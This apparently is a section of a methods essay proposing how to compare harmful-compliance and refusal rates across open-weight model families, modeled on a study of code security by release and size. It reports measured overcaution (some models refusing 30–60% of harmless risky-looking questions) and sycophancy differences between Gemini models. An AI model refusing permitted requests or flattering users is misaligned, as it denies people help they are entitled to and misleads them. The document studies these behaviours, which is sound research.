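Size and date are hard to separate when each developer contributes only one or two models. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used a better design for this in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, though they studied the security of code that models write. They tested seven families, five of them open-weight, at three successive releases, with both a flagship and a compact model wherever the developer offered them. The 32 models each wrote 100 solutions to 119 programming tasks. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another checked whether it withstood an attack. The outcome is the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that work and are secure.

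Comparing releases within a family holds the developer fixed, and comparing the flagship with the compact model of the same release also holds the approximate release date fixed. Of 22 flagship-compact comparisons, nine showed a significant difference, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of those nine. Alibaba's Qwen models showed no significant difference between flagship and compact models when each model had one attempt at a task.

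Four open-weight families kept the same total parameter count between their first two releases, so we can see what happens when only the release changes. The table shows how much each family's single-attempt gap changed from its first model, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Family | First and second models | Change at second release | Third model | Change at third release |
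|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and V3.2 (671B) | −1.1 (not significant) | V4 Pro (1.6T) | −9.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 and 4.7 (355B) | −1.4 (not significant) | GLM 5.2 (744B) | −4.6 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 and M2.5 (230B) | +1.0 (not significant) | M3 (428B) | −5.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and K2.5 (1T) | +0.5 (not significant) | Kimi K2.7 Code (1T) | −3.7 |

None of the four developers improved significantly while model size stayed the same. DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax improved when they released models about twice as large, so their gains could come from size, newer training or both. Moonshot's gain came without an increase in model size, but its newest model is specialized for code. The first two releases were also only two to five months apart for every family except DeepSeek.

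DeepSeek's compact model helps separate the effect of size from that of newer training. V4 Flash has 284B parameters and came out on the same day as V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider. Since V4 Pro improved on V3 by 9.4 points, V4 Flash was still 3.5 points better than V3, which is more than twice its size. Newer training therefore probably helped even without greater size, although the researchers didn't test that difference for significance.

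The number of attempts also matters. When each model had 50 attempts per task, DeepSeek's gap narrowed by 11.4 points between the two 671B models, but Z.ai's and Moonshot's gaps widened by about 4 points at equal size. Santos de Moura and colleagues also acknowledge that successive releases can differ in reasoning and code specialization.

The same study design can be used to compare refusals, but the numbers themselves don't apply, because writing insecure code is not the same as complying with a harmful request. The design's main weakness is that the researchers ran separate regressions for release and for tier, and Qwen was the only open-weight family with a compact model at every release.

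### A design for comparing developers

A study of harmful compliance could use the same layout for Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Before testing, the researchers should write down their research question and whether each variable is a confounder or a mediator. This step is easy to skip. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* found that only four of 84 reviews of health inequalities clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and only two drew a causal diagram.

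The next step is to test at least three sizes from one generation of each family, then repeat this for a second generation. This shows how size affects the rate when the developer is the same. Six developers with three sizes, two generations and two reasoning modes would give 72 configurations. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts each, that makes 144,000 answers, well under half the number of programs in the code study. However, some of these configurations don't exist. OpenAI has released only two sizes of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek made its small distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, so they shouldn't stand in for DeepSeek's missing sizes.

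The researchers would then pick matched sets across families using rules fixed in advance, with separate limits for total and active parameters. They should avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of models. Wang, Han and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two safety benchmarks in seven models, but it disappeared (+0.02) in a group of 18 models. A quarter of random sets of seven models from the larger group gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

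Evaluators should test every configuration on the same direct requests and attacks, with reasoning on and off where the developer allows it. A judge should score reasoning and answers separately, and record whether answers that don't refuse contain usable help.

Every run should include harmless control prompts. When Wang, Han and colleagues sent models harmless questions that only looked risky, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them and o3-mini 30%, while the other models refused 15% or less. All the models refused at least 83% of openly harmful prompts, so a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown the largest difference between them.

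One regression can then use all the results:

rate = α + β₁S + β₂D + β₃(S × D) + β₄R + ε

Here α is a separate value for each family, S is size, D is release date, R is 1 with reasoning on and 0 with it off, and ε is what remains. The product S × D lets the effect of size change over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports such a change in Google's closed Gemini models. In Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model flattered users 0.23 points more than the smaller Flash model on the study's scale, while in Gemini 3.0 the larger models flattered users 0.06 points less than the smaller ones. A single size coefficient would average these into a small positive effect that describes neither generation. Because reasoning helps some families and harms others, researchers should also estimate β₄ separately for each family where they have enough models.

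Finally, the study should report the gap between each pair of developers before any adjustment, after adjusting for each factor alone, and after adjusting for all of them. Adding the factors in only one order isn't enough, because size and release date overlap, and any part of the gap that both could explain is attributed to whichever is added first.
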